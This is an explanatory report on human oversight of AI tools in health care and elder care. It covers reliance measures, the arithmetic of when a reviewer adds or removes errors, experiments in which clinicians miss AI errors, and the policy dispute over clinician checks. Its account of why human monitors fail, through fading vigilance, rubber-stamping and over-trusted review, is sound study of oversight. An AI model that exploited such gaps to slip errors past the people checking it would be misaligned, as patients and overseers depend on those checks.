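# Human Oversight of AI in Health Care and Caregiving: Its Effect on Reliance and the Forms It Takes

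## What human oversight and overreliance mean in care

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) in care means that a person can monitor an AI system's outputs and correct, block or stop them. Hospitals, care homes and families use it as a safeguard because tools that read scans, draft letters or answer questions about medicines sometimes make mistakes. This safeguard rests on the assumption that the person checking a tool will notice its mistakes before anyone acts on them.

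Suppose a man of 81 comes home with a new blood-pressure tablet. He already takes five other medicines, one of them a painkiller. He asks a chatbot whether the tablet is safe with the painkiller, and the chatbot replies that it is. (Such chatbots run on a large language model, or LLM, an AI system that learns from text and answers in ordinary language.) That evening his daughter reads the exchange on his phone and sees nothing wrong. His pharmacist or doctor could spot a bad answer but may never see the exchange.

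The father is the user, the person who acts on the AI's output. The daughter is an overseer, a person who checks it, and the pharmacist becomes one if the answer reaches the pharmacy. One person can hold both roles. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who works with a diagnostic tool and also overrides its errors. The paper defines oversight as a deliberate activity that particular people are assigned to and trained for, which is too strict for everyday care. It excludes the daughter, although she can see the answer and stop her father from acting on it, and she is the only person checking it when no professional does.

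Exchanges like this one are common. In a June 2026 survey, 34% of US adults, and 17% of those aged 65 or over, used chatbots for health (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). Among people who had recently asked an AI tool about health, 46% had asked about the side effects of medicines (West Health, 2026, *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI*). Texas 2036, a policy group, cites a poll from early 2026 in which 58% of adults who asked an AI tool about physical health followed up with a doctor or other provider. Some of them may not have shown the provider the chatbot's answer, so the share of answers that a professional checks is probably lower.

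In the story, the father relies on the chatbot when he swallows the tablet, and the daughter relies on it too if she approves a fluent answer without looking anything up. Professionals can rely on AI in the same way. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, an interview study about patients with several long-term conditions, 16 of 20 participants agreed that an experienced clinician and an informed patient must oversee any decision an AI tool advises. But one of the GPs said he would not double-check the tool, because checking would remove its value. Oversight may therefore lead a patient to rely less on the AI because a doctor is there, while the doctor relies on it more.

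### Following and rejecting advice

Overreliance means acting on an incorrect AI output when one could have rejected it. Underreliance means rejecting a correct one. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and rejecting its output when it is wrong.

| | The person follows the AI | The person rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance (by an overseer: a false override) |
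| The AI is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance (by an overseer: a detected error) |

This table gives two measures of an overseer's work. The detection rate is the share of the AI's errors that the overseer catches. False overrides are correct outputs that the overseer rejects. They are easy to overlook because people tend to treat the human answer as the true one. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI models and human staff extracted quality measures from hospital records. Human error accounted for nearly half of the discrepancies between them.

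*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behavior, separate from any feeling about the machine. Automation bias, by contrast, is a tendency to accept a machine's output instead of seeking information and using one's own judgment. It is one cause of overreliance, as are haste and ignorance of the subject.

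The table classifies each case by how it turned out. If a nurse follows a tool with a long record of good advice and the tool is wrong this time, the case counts as overreliance, even though her decision may have been sensible. A single instance of overreliance is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, and researchers look at rates over many cases.

### How experiments measure reliance

Most experiments use two steps. The participant answers alone, then sees the AI's advice and gives a final answer. Suppose a pharmacist judges 100 pairs of medicines as safe or unsafe together, with these (invented) results:

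| Pharmacist's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Right in all 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches to the AI in 12, stays wrong in 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Stays right in 7, switches to the AI in 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Wrong in all 10 |

The simplest measure is the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person goes over to the AI's answer. Here the pharmacist and the AI disagreed 30 times and the pharmacist switched 15 times, which gives 50%. That number mixes 12 good switches with 3 bad ones. Two newer ratios separate them:

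- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who started out wrong rightly switches to correct advice: 12 of 20, or 60%.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person who started out right keeps that answer against wrong advice: 7 of 10, or 70%.

Both ratios leave out the 70 cases in which the pharmacist and the AI agreed from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains that without an initial disagreement, nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence. Leaving these cases out is reasonable when studying influence, but it matters for patient safety. In this example, the AI was wrong 20 times and the pharmacist caught 7 of those errors. That is a detection rate of 35%, half the figure for relative self-reliance. The pharmacist also wrongly overrode 8 of the AI's 80 correct outputs, or 10%.

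The same gap appears in real data. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) had 223 dermatologists rate 24 sets of skin images on a scale from benign to malignant, before and after seeing advice that was wrong for 5 of the 24. Relative AI reliance was 10% (139 of 1,384 cases) and relative self-reliance was 85.6% (487 of 569). These figures suggest the doctors rarely changed their ratings because of the advice. Yet they ended with a correct rating in only 490 of the 1,115 cases with wrong advice (44%, calculated from the paper's counts), mostly because their first rating was already wrong. The scoring accounts for part of this, since any rating in the middle of the scale, from 41 to 60, counted as wrong whichever way the doctor was leaning.

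A sliding scale also allows a finer measure, the weight of advice. It divides the distance a person moved by the distance the person could have moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's advice − first answer)

If a doctor estimates a 40% chance of cancer, sees the AI's estimate of 80% and settles on 50%, the doctor has moved 10 of the 40 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight given to the advice is 10/40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it fully. The formula doesn't account for whether the advice was right, so researchers have to calculate the weight separately for correct and incorrect advice.

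A combined score for appropriate reliance can hide how often people override wrong AI advice, which is what matters most to a patient. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

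There are reasons to be careful about applying any of these numbers to care. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Twenty of them tested novices, and 20 used the two-step design, in which people record their own judgment before they see the AI's. That step is itself a known way to reduce overreliance, called cognitive forcing. Staff on a busy ward rarely work this way, so the standard experiment may make people look more careful than they are at work.

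These measures suit chatbots less well than AI tools that read scans. The father asked one question and got one verdict, which he could accept or reject, but longer conversations are seldom that simple. Over six or seven messages, a chatbot may be right about a painkiller and wrong about a dose, and the person may act on only part of what it wrote. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that researchers should follow such conversations turn by turn, record whether people open the sources, and look at what happened afterwards.

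### Why stated trust is a poor guide

Surveys mostly ask people how much they trust AI. Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Reliance is whether people act on the advice. The two are only loosely related. Among the dermatologists, stated trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how far they moved towards the advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a questionnaire about trust and intentions explained 18% of the variation in how often participants went along with the AI.

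People follow advice they half believe because it saves time, or because no other advice is to be had. West Health found that only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information and about a third distrusted it. Even so, 14% had skipped a visit to a provider because of what the AI told them. (Some of the skippers may belong to the trusting third.)

More trust does not bring better reliance either. In the study by Küper and colleagues, the more trusting dermatologists followed more of the correct advice, but they also gave way to the wrong advice more often.

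Survey questions about trust in AI can also measure something other than whether people believe its answers. AARP, the American organisation for people over 50, describes a gap between use and trust. It reports that 41% of AI users in that age group had asked an AI tool about health, while 69% of the whole age group were uncomfortable giving such a tool their health information. Much of that discomfort concerned privacy, and a person who refuses to upload a blood test can still believe what a chatbot says about a medicine.

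### The tools

Six kinds of AI tool come up most often in the care of older people.

- Diagnostic aids mark suspicious areas on a scan or estimate the probability of a disease.
- Drafting tools write visit notes, discharge instructions and replies to patients for a clinician to check.
- Health chatbots answer questions from patients and relatives directly, usually with no clinician present.
- Monitoring systems in homes and care homes use sensors to pick up falls or changes in routine, and alert a relative or a member of staff.
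- Companion devices hold conversations, give reminders and keep people company.
- Prescription tools handle requests for medicines; the one in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* processes renewals of drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed.

A patient can use such a tool without knowing it. In a 2026 survey that AARP cites, 81% of US physicians used AI in their work, often for discharge instructions and visit notes, but only 9% of adults over 50 recalled a provider ever explaining that AI was part of their care. Someone who unknowingly follows AI-drafted discharge instructions at home relies on the AI without having any attitude towards it.

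### Forms of oversight

The main difference between forms of oversight is when the person acts.

- Approval before use: no output takes effect until a person has approved it.
- Live monitoring: a person watches while the system runs and can step in.
- Review by exception: the AI acts alone and passes to a person only the cases it flags.
- Review after use: the output takes effect first and a person checks it soon afterwards.
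- Sampling audit: a person checks a random share of past outputs.

They differ also in who does the checking.

- A clinician, such as a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, checks outputs against medical knowledge and the patient's record.
- A care worker checks them against what he or she sees of the person every day.
- A family member checks them against long acquaintance, often with no training and no formal role.
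- An institution, such as a hospital or care provider, watches results across many patients and can change or withdraw the tool.

One tool can pass through several of these forms of oversight. Under the plan in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), physicians first approve every AI-generated prescription renewal, then review renewals soon after the tool issues them, and finally check random samples. Approval before use can keep a wrong dose from reaching the patient, while a sampling audit can only reveal that the tool has been getting doses wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* accordingly accepts checks after the fact for some administrative tasks and asks for stronger controls beforehand in diagnosis and treatment.

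Researchers often use other names for oversight. Poursoltan and colleagues write "human-in-the-loop" when staff review an AI output and decide whether to use it, and "human-on-the-loop" when the AI acts first and staff look later or only at flagged cases. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the field, found no standard terminology and also listed humans over, under and along the loop.

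*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* calls oversight formal when the workflow merely contains a review step, and meaningful when the reviewer also has the time, information and competence to judge the output and does not simply approve everything. The daughter with the phone has time but may not meet the other conditions.

### Why old age matters

The harm a wrong answer can do depends partly on the patient's age. The father already takes five medicines, and his new tablet could interact with any of them, but he asked about only one. A chatbot that answers his question correctly but doesn't mention the other four may still leave him in danger.

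In *GrandGuard*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) compiled 50 types of risk in older people's conversations with chatbots, from unsafe medication guidance to poor advice on scams. They included a risk only if the same exchange would be materially safer for a typical younger adult. Their example is a request for help with repairing a ceiling light alone in the dark, which is fairly harmless for a 30-year-old but could leave an 85-year-old with a broken hip. The list is useful for identifying what can go wrong, but less reliable as a description of older people. The paper contrasts younger adults who "critically detect misinformation" with older adults who are more easily misled, as though age alone explained the difference.

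Older people differ in how well they can check an AI tool. Some have poor sight or hearing and miss a warning on a screen or an alarm in the next room. Some have dementia and cannot weigh an answer or remember it. Many have neither problem and know their own medicines better than their relatives do. *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* (An, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 72 papers and names the variety among older adults as one of the main difficulties for designers. Participants in those papers were mostly reluctant to accept conversational agents, which hardly suggests that older people are too trusting, although highly educated women were over-represented among them.

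Decisions in later life are also often shared. AARP describes a woman who enters the needs of her legally blind 92-year-old father, including his medication routines, into an AI tool. The tool produces a daily plan for him, which she sends to her brother. The father may be unable to read the plan himself. His daughter both uses the tool and oversees it, and her brother can catch a mistake only if he checks the plan against the prescriptions before following it.

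## Why a human check can reduce errors, and when it adds them

A person who checks an AI tool's outputs removes an error when they catch a wrong output and adds one when they override a correct output. The check reduces errors overall if it removes more than it adds, which depends heavily on how accurate the tool already is.

### The arithmetic of a check

Let p be the AI's error rate, d the overseer's detection rate and f the share of correct outputs that the overseer falsely overrides. Assume that the overseer puts right every error she catches, and that every false override leaves the patient with a wrong answer. Then:

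error rate after review = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

The first part counts the errors she misses and the second counts the errors she adds.

An overseer might catch half of the AI's errors (d = 0.5) and wrongly reject 3% of its correct outputs (f = 0.03). If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 1,000 outputs contain 100 errors. She would catch 50 of them and spoil 27 of the 900 correct outputs, leaving 77 errors, or 7.7%, so the check would reduce errors. If the AI were wrong only 2% of the time, she would catch 10 of its 20 errors but spoil about 29 of the 980 correct outputs. The error rate after review would be about 3.9%, nearly double the 2% rate without her.

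To find the point where her check makes no difference, set the error rate after review equal to p. The equation reduces to pd = (1 − p)f, which gives:

break-even error rate = f / (d + f)

The break-even AI error rate here is 0.03 / 0.53, or about 5.7%. If the AI is wrong less often than that, this overseer adds more errors than she removes.

| AI's error rate | Errors missed per 1,000 outputs | Errors added per 1,000 outputs | Error rate after review |
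|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 24 | 12.4% |
| 10% | 50 | 27 | 7.7% |
| 5.7% | 28.3 | 28.3 | 5.7% |
| 2% | 10 | 29.4 | 3.9% |
| 0% | 0 | 30 | 3.0% |

In the last row, the AI is always right, but 3% of the final answers would still be wrong because she would override some of its answers.

The formula weights all errors equally, but in care some do more harm than others. Missing a dangerous interaction between two medicines can put a man in hospital, while wrongly rejecting a safe tablet may mean only a phone call and a day's delay. With the 2% AI, the overseer removes 10 errors and adds about 29, so her check is still worth having if a missed error does more than three times the harm of a false override.

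Wrongly overriding an AI tool can also harm patients. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If the specialist defers to the tool and it is wrong, the patient has a needless biopsy, but overriding the tool when it is right delays treatment of the cancer.

### What happens as errors grow rarer

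As an AI tool improves, its overseer may have to become far more discriminating for her checks to keep reducing errors. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, checking it reduces errors only if the rate at which she catches its errors is more than 9 times the rate at which she overrides its correct outputs. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time, the first rate has to be more than 49 times the second.

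Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), in an argument about the limits of human review, points out that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, warns of a "vigilance decrement", in which clinicians grow less watchful because a tool rarely errs. If the detection rate in the example fell from 50% to 25%, the AI that errs 2% of the time would be wrong 4.4% of the time after human review, and the break-even error rate would rise to 10.7%.

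In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with people supervising AI agents, some tasks contained a defect with no outward sign. Participants resolved 12 of 24 such defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This suggests that attention may fade quickly, though the numbers are small and the participants were not checking medical advice. Many of those who missed a defect felt highly confident afterwards, which makes it harder to rely on overseers' own sense of whether theyached properly.

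Motivation may fade along with attention. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which people put in less effort as the AI they work with becomes more accurate. In related work on pay, summarized in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton business school professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon conclude that the cost of keeping people vigilant rises sharply as errors become rare. If an AI is right 98% of the time, an overseer who approves everything unread will also be right 98% of the time, and her employer can hardly tell her from a careful colleague. Doctors and pharmacists have professional reasons to take care that such models leave out, but those reasons don't give them more time to check.

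The output of chatbots and drafting tools can be harder to check. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing, contrasts these general-purpose systems with narrow tools that produce a single score. A professional can compare a score with what they already know about the case. A general-purpose system does the whole analysis, so the reviewer can find a mistake only by already knowing the right answer or working it out again. A doctor who wants to be sure that an AI-written discharge summary hasn't left out an allergy must reread the notes, which is the work the tool was meant to save. Some errors are still quick to check for. A pharmacist needs only a minute or so to look up whether two medicines interact, even if the chatbot's answer was long.

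One response is to check fewer outputs. The break-even rate applies to any group of outputs, so an overseer can reduce errors by reviewing only the uncertain ones, even where reviewing everything would add errors. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, propose two thresholds on the AI's confidence score. The system accepts cases above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to a person. Suppose the AI with the 2% error rate marks 100 of its 1,000 outputs as uncertain, and 15 of its 20 errors are among them. If the same overseer reviews only those 100, about 15 errors remain in the whole 1,000, compared with 20 with no review and 39 with full review.

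The scheme works only if the AI tends to be unsure when it is wrong. The chatbot that told the father his tablet was safe may have given no sign of doubt. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, also object that if machines take the routine cases, clinicians are left with only the hardest ones and lose the practice that keeps them skilled. The arithmetic leaves out this loss of skill, which would lower the detection rate years later.

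### When the user relaxes

An overseer who stops looking altogether has a detection rate of zero and makes no false overrides, so by the formula her check has no effect on the number of errors. It becomes harmful if somebody else takes less care because of it.

The user can often catch an error himself. The father might read the leaflet in the box, or remember a warning from his doctor. Let c be the share of the AI's errors that a user catches when he believes nobody else is checking, and c′ the smaller share he catches when he has heard that someone is. Without oversight, a share 1 − c of the errors gets through. With oversight, an error has to get past both people. Oversight therefore lets more errors through whenever:

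(1 − d)(1 − c′) > 1 − c

Suppose a user catches 40% of errors when he works alone, but only 20% when he thinks someone else is checking. Alone, he lets 60% through. If an overseer catches 16% of errors, 67% (0.84 × 0.8) still get through, so the patient is safer without her. If she catches half, 40% get through. With these figures, she has to catch at least 25% just to make up for the user's reduced care, or 40% if he stops checking completely.

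These figures are illustrative, and multiplying the two shares assumes that the user is as likely to catch an error the overseer missed as any other error. That assumption may be wrong in either direction. If the daughter misses a smoothly worded mistake, her father will probably miss it too. If he catches only errors that she would have caught anyway, 50% get through in the better case instead of 40%. But a pharmacist and a patient may catch different errors, because the pharmacist knows about drugs and the patient knows about his own body. If they never catch the same error, only 30% get through.

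In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article by psychologists and legal scholars, reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept an AI system when a human is involved, and argues that this can happen even when the human changes nothing. *Integrating symptom science and precision health to enhance palliative care outcomes* also cites experiments in which a human in the loop raised acceptance of the AI's recommendations without necessarily making decisions more accurate. Greater acceptance doesn't necessarily mean that users catch fewer errors, and it can even help, since a reassured patient is also less likely to refuse correct advice. These findings make it plausible that users relax and that c drops to c′, but they don't give the size of the drop.

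### Two tests of success

A human check succeeds by a demanding standard if the human and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and by a more lenient standard if they do no worse than the human alone.

The pharmacist who judged 100 pairs of medicines shows how far apart the two can be. His first answers were right in 70 cases and the AI was right in 80. Together they got 79. The AI clearly helped the pharmacist, but the pharmacist did not help the AI, which would have done slightly better by itself. (With a detection rate of 35% and false overrides at 10%, his break-even point was an AI error rate of 22%, and this AI was wrong 20% of the time.)

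Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of effective oversight. In handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person spots wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the most ambitious level, the human and the AI together outperform either one alone. Only synergy is sure to pass the demanding test. An overseer who is good at detecting errors can still fail it by overriding too many correct outputs.

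According to In-Mind, people working with AI seldom do better than the AI alone, though they may do slightly better than people without it. In the article's hypothetical example, an AI diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors diagnose 80% correctly. The pair's score depends on how often those doctors can tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. If they insisted on their own diagnosis at every disagreement, the pair would score 80%, no better than the doctors alone. To beat 90%, they would have to overrule the AI mainly when it is wrong and they are right, which is possible but takes a different skill from diagnosing well.

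The evidence on LLMs is still unsettled. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* describes a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues in which the average results sometimes favored clinicians working with a model, but the results were so uncertain that another hospital could not count on a gain.

The right test depends on what would happen otherwise. A hospital that already employs radiologists and is considering an AI tool needs to know whether the tool will make them worse at their job, so the lenient test fits. A health service deciding whether to pay pharmacists to approve every prescription renewal the AI issues could run the AI without them, so it should use the demanding test.

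### What an overseer needs

A person's detection rate varies with circumstances. The same doctor may catch an error on a quiet morning and miss it at the end of a night shift. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) lists four conditions for meaningful oversight, taken from an article by van de Sande and colleagues: epistemic capacity (knowledge), cognitive space (time and attention), decisional authority, and intervention effectiveness (a real chance to intervene).

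The person checking an AI's output needs to know both the subject and the tool, and the daughter using the chatbot on her phone knows neither. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* asks that clinicians understand how a system tends to fail and be able to inspect the clinical information behind its output.

A doctor with twenty AI-drafted replies to approve between two patients lacks the time and attention to check them properly. A care assistant may spot a wrong dose in an AI-written plan but lack the authority to change it. The overseer must also see the output early enough to intervene. The daughter read the chatbot's answer in the evening, so if her father took the tablet at lunch, even a pharmacist in her place could not have prevented the first dose.

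Knowledge, time and attention affect how many errors an overseer notices and how many correct outputs she wrongly rejects. Authority and timing affect whether she can correct the errors she notices, which was assumed in the formula. If only half of her interventions take effect, a detection rate of 50% is effectively 25%. Half of her false overrides also fail to take effect, so the break-even point stays the same, but the check prevents fewer errors and adds fewer.

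*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a different list of conditions and counts oversight as effective if and only if the overseer has all four: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power and epistemic access roughly match authority and knowledge. Fitting intentions means that the overseer wants to do the job properly, not just clear the queue. According to the paper, some settings demand more of each condition than others.

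These lists are sensible, but a hospital could satisfy every item and still not know its detection rate. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (Yu, 2026) makes the general point that a safeguard should be judged by whether it works in the conditions where the patient needs it.

### The dispute over requiring a clinician

Official bodies mostly favor a clinician's check. Toro-Tobon and colleagues write that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization (WHO) all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. *Beyond the Algorithm* quotes the WHO's position that "humans should remain in full control of health-care systems and medical decisions". The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" because it wants AI to support human decisions. Patients seem to agree. In a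 World Endoscopy Organization survey, 92.3% of patients considered an endoscopist's oversight necessary, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*.

The strongest argument for a human check is that a clinician has information about the patient that the tool lacks. Toma and Yusupov imagine a tool that detects 95% of pneumonias on chest X-rays and correctly clears 90% of people without the disease. Those rates alone don't show whether a particular patient with a positive result is ill. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. The tool flags about 48 of them, and also 95 healthy people, so two-thirds of its alarms are false. That is far above the error rate at which a doctor's check would be likely to add as many errors as it removes, and a doctor who knows that a patient has no fever or cough can correct many of these false alarms. The argument is weaker for the 857 or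 so patients the tool clears. Only two or three of them have pneumonia, so a doctor's second look is more likely to add errors than to remove them.

Several critics doubt that clinicians can do what the official position requires. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, published in the medical journal *JAMA*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue that human vigilance is too unreliable to guarantee the safe use of AI. Experiments have to measure how many errors clinicians catch. But the commentary also suggests design strategies to make vigilance more effective. Defenders of the clinician's check can therefore argue that, if better design can raise the detection rate, poor performance today is a reason to redesign the check before giving up on it.

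Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requiring oversight can itself do harm. Green examined 41 policy documents that restrict fully automated decisions, protect staff discretion or call for "meaningful" oversight, and concludes that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies requires. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct at three times the true rate. American judges, by contrast, often overrode risk scores, but they did so badly, typically detaining people whom the tool would have released.

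Green argues that because the check doesn't work, requiring one gives agencies a false sense of security, makes a faulty tool look fit for use, and shifts blame onto front-line staff. If staff have to override a tool often, the agency should improve it or stop using it. Green finds the same confusion in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which let judges consult a risk score in sentencing so long as it did not determine the sentence. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so it is pointless if the judge would have passed the same sentence anyway. A doctor who may use an AI tool but must not rely on it is in a similar position.

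Green proposes an institutional alternative in which an agency would have to justify the tool in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before using it.

Much of this evidence comes from courts, policing and experiments with lay people. Medicine has an advantage over the courts because a doctor who disagrees with a tool can often order another test, while a judge cannot find out whether a defendant would have reoffended. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of its errors. So human checks sometimes work, and supporters of oversight could accept Green's demand for evidence beforehand. The proposal seems less likely to help the father, since no agency decided that he should use a chatbot.

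Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, agrees that clinicians are poorly prepared to act as the final check, and adds that there is often no clinician to do it. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price gives the example of a tool that does an ophthalmologist's work but needs an ophthalmologist to confirm its answers, which makes it worthless in a place without eye doctors. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop*, similarly call oversight that depends on constant human availability "structurally unrealistic" in low-income countries.

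Price therefore wants developers to build some tools for use without expert supervision, and regulators to test them for that use. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* explains that the FDA would ask how a system performs with minimal input from clinicians, and that experts would later audit random samples of its work. Where clinicians stay in the loop, hospitals should give them a clear and limited task. A doctor may be good at explaining a result kindly to a patient but unable to verify it.

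One of Price's own examples is an algorithm for detecting pneumonia that worked at the hospital that developed it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of the hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. Without supervision, such a tool could fail where nobody is able to notice. Random audits might not reveal the problem quickly. If a tool's error rate doubled from 1% to 2%, an auditor who read 200 outputs would expect four errors instead of two, but would find four or more about one time in seven even if the rate had not changed. Price's best answer is that many places would otherwise have no specialist care at all, and a tool with known faults may be better than that.

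In *Governing Generative AI for Healthy Ageing*, Ferreira, Tukaiev and Giannouli (2026) make the most pointed criticism of human oversight in geriatric care. They write that generic promises of oversight frequently act as "epistemic placebos", which make a tool look safe although nobody adequately verifies its output. In the terms used above, the detection rate is close to zero, but users still become less careful. The paper is conceptual, and "frequently" is not based on a count of services.

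The best reply is to specify what the promised human review will involve. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that institutions state who reviews the AI's decisions, when, with what information and with what power to reverse them. Ferreira and colleagues propose something similar, with stricter checks for riskier outputs. Under their scheme, a care professional or relative may review a companionship message, but medication reminders need traceable sources, and a suggested care plan for a frail person needs independent validation with written reasons. The daughter could therefore approve a friendly note to her father, but her glance at the chatbot's answer about his tablet would not count as a check.

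## Experiments on whether clinicians catch AI errors

A hospital that asks its doctors to supervise an AI tool needs to know how many of the tool's errors they would catch. Its records rarely show this, because an error that everybody missed looks just like a correct answer. Researchers therefore use cases with known answers, give clinicians AI advice that is wrong in some of them, and count how often the clinicians accept the wrong advice.

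Six such experiments with doctors and medical trainees appeared in 2025 and 2026. Four yield detection rates, which range from about 16% to 58%. Some of that spread comes from differences in the tasks, which included editing a letter and listening for a heart murmur, and in how the researchers calculated the rates.

### Checking what an AI has written

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues simulated a patient portal where an AI tool drafts replies to patients' messages for doctors to edit and send. According to the summary in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission. The researchers checked whether each physician's edits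 removed the error before the reply was "sent".

On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 missed any given faulty draft, and only one physician fixed all four. Yet 90% of the participants agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

The 33% is a rough figure because it is based on 80 chances to catch an error, four for each of the 20 physicians. Every participant also worked from drafts, so the experiment did not measure how many mistakes the same doctors would make in replies they wrote themselves.

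Junior clinicians caught even fewer errors in a September 2026 study, also in *npj Digital Medicine*. They looked for hallucinations, the false statements that language models generate, in medical information written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), a doctor's commentary on this research, reports that they caught 15.8% of the hallucinations and that 13% of the clinicians caught none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

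A detection rate of 16% is low enough that adding an overseer can let more errors through, as it did in the earlier example of a user who checks less because someone else is checking.

The two groups read different texts with different errors, so the gap between 33% and 16% may not be due to seniority. Some errors are much harder to find than others. Ashoo divides the work of verifying an AI's answer into three steps: confirming that the cited sources exist and contain the claim, judging whether the AI interpreted them correctly, and judging whether its conclusion follows and suits this patient. A doctor can do the first step quickly, but the last can take as long as working out the answer from scratch. Omissions are even harder to catch, because a missing warning leaves no false sentence for the doctor to notice.

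### Diagnosing with a chatbot at hand

In a randomized trial in Pakistan, published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026, Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors trained to use large language models (LLMs) catch the models' errors. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. According to the trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients from written descriptions. They could consult the usual medical references and choose whether to open GPT-4o's recommendation for each case. Half the doctors had access to unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

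The main outcome was a reasoning score. Under the trial's registered plan, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025), doctors earned points for listing plausible diagnoses, citing findings for and against each, naming the most likely one and proposing sensible next steps. Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval in the preprint of about 8 to 20. Scores for the top diagnosis alone were 90.5% with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

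These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If they cover all six cases, as the registered plan implies, the advice offered to the flawed group contained errors in only three. If doctors in that group did as well as the other group on the three cases with error-free advice, their score for the top diagnosis on the remaining three was about 62%, nearly 29 points lower than with error-free advice. Even that gap may understate the effect, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

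Every participant in the trial had received AI training, so the trial can't support Ashoo's conclusion that the training made no difference. The doctors might have done even worse without it. The trial does show that wrong advice could still do considerable damage after 20 hours of instruction.

Qazi and colleagues describe this damage as automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A doctor who gets a false lead from a senior colleague or an outdated textbook may err just as badly, and that would not be called automation bias. The trial cannot settle the question because all the planted errors came from one source, ChatGPT.

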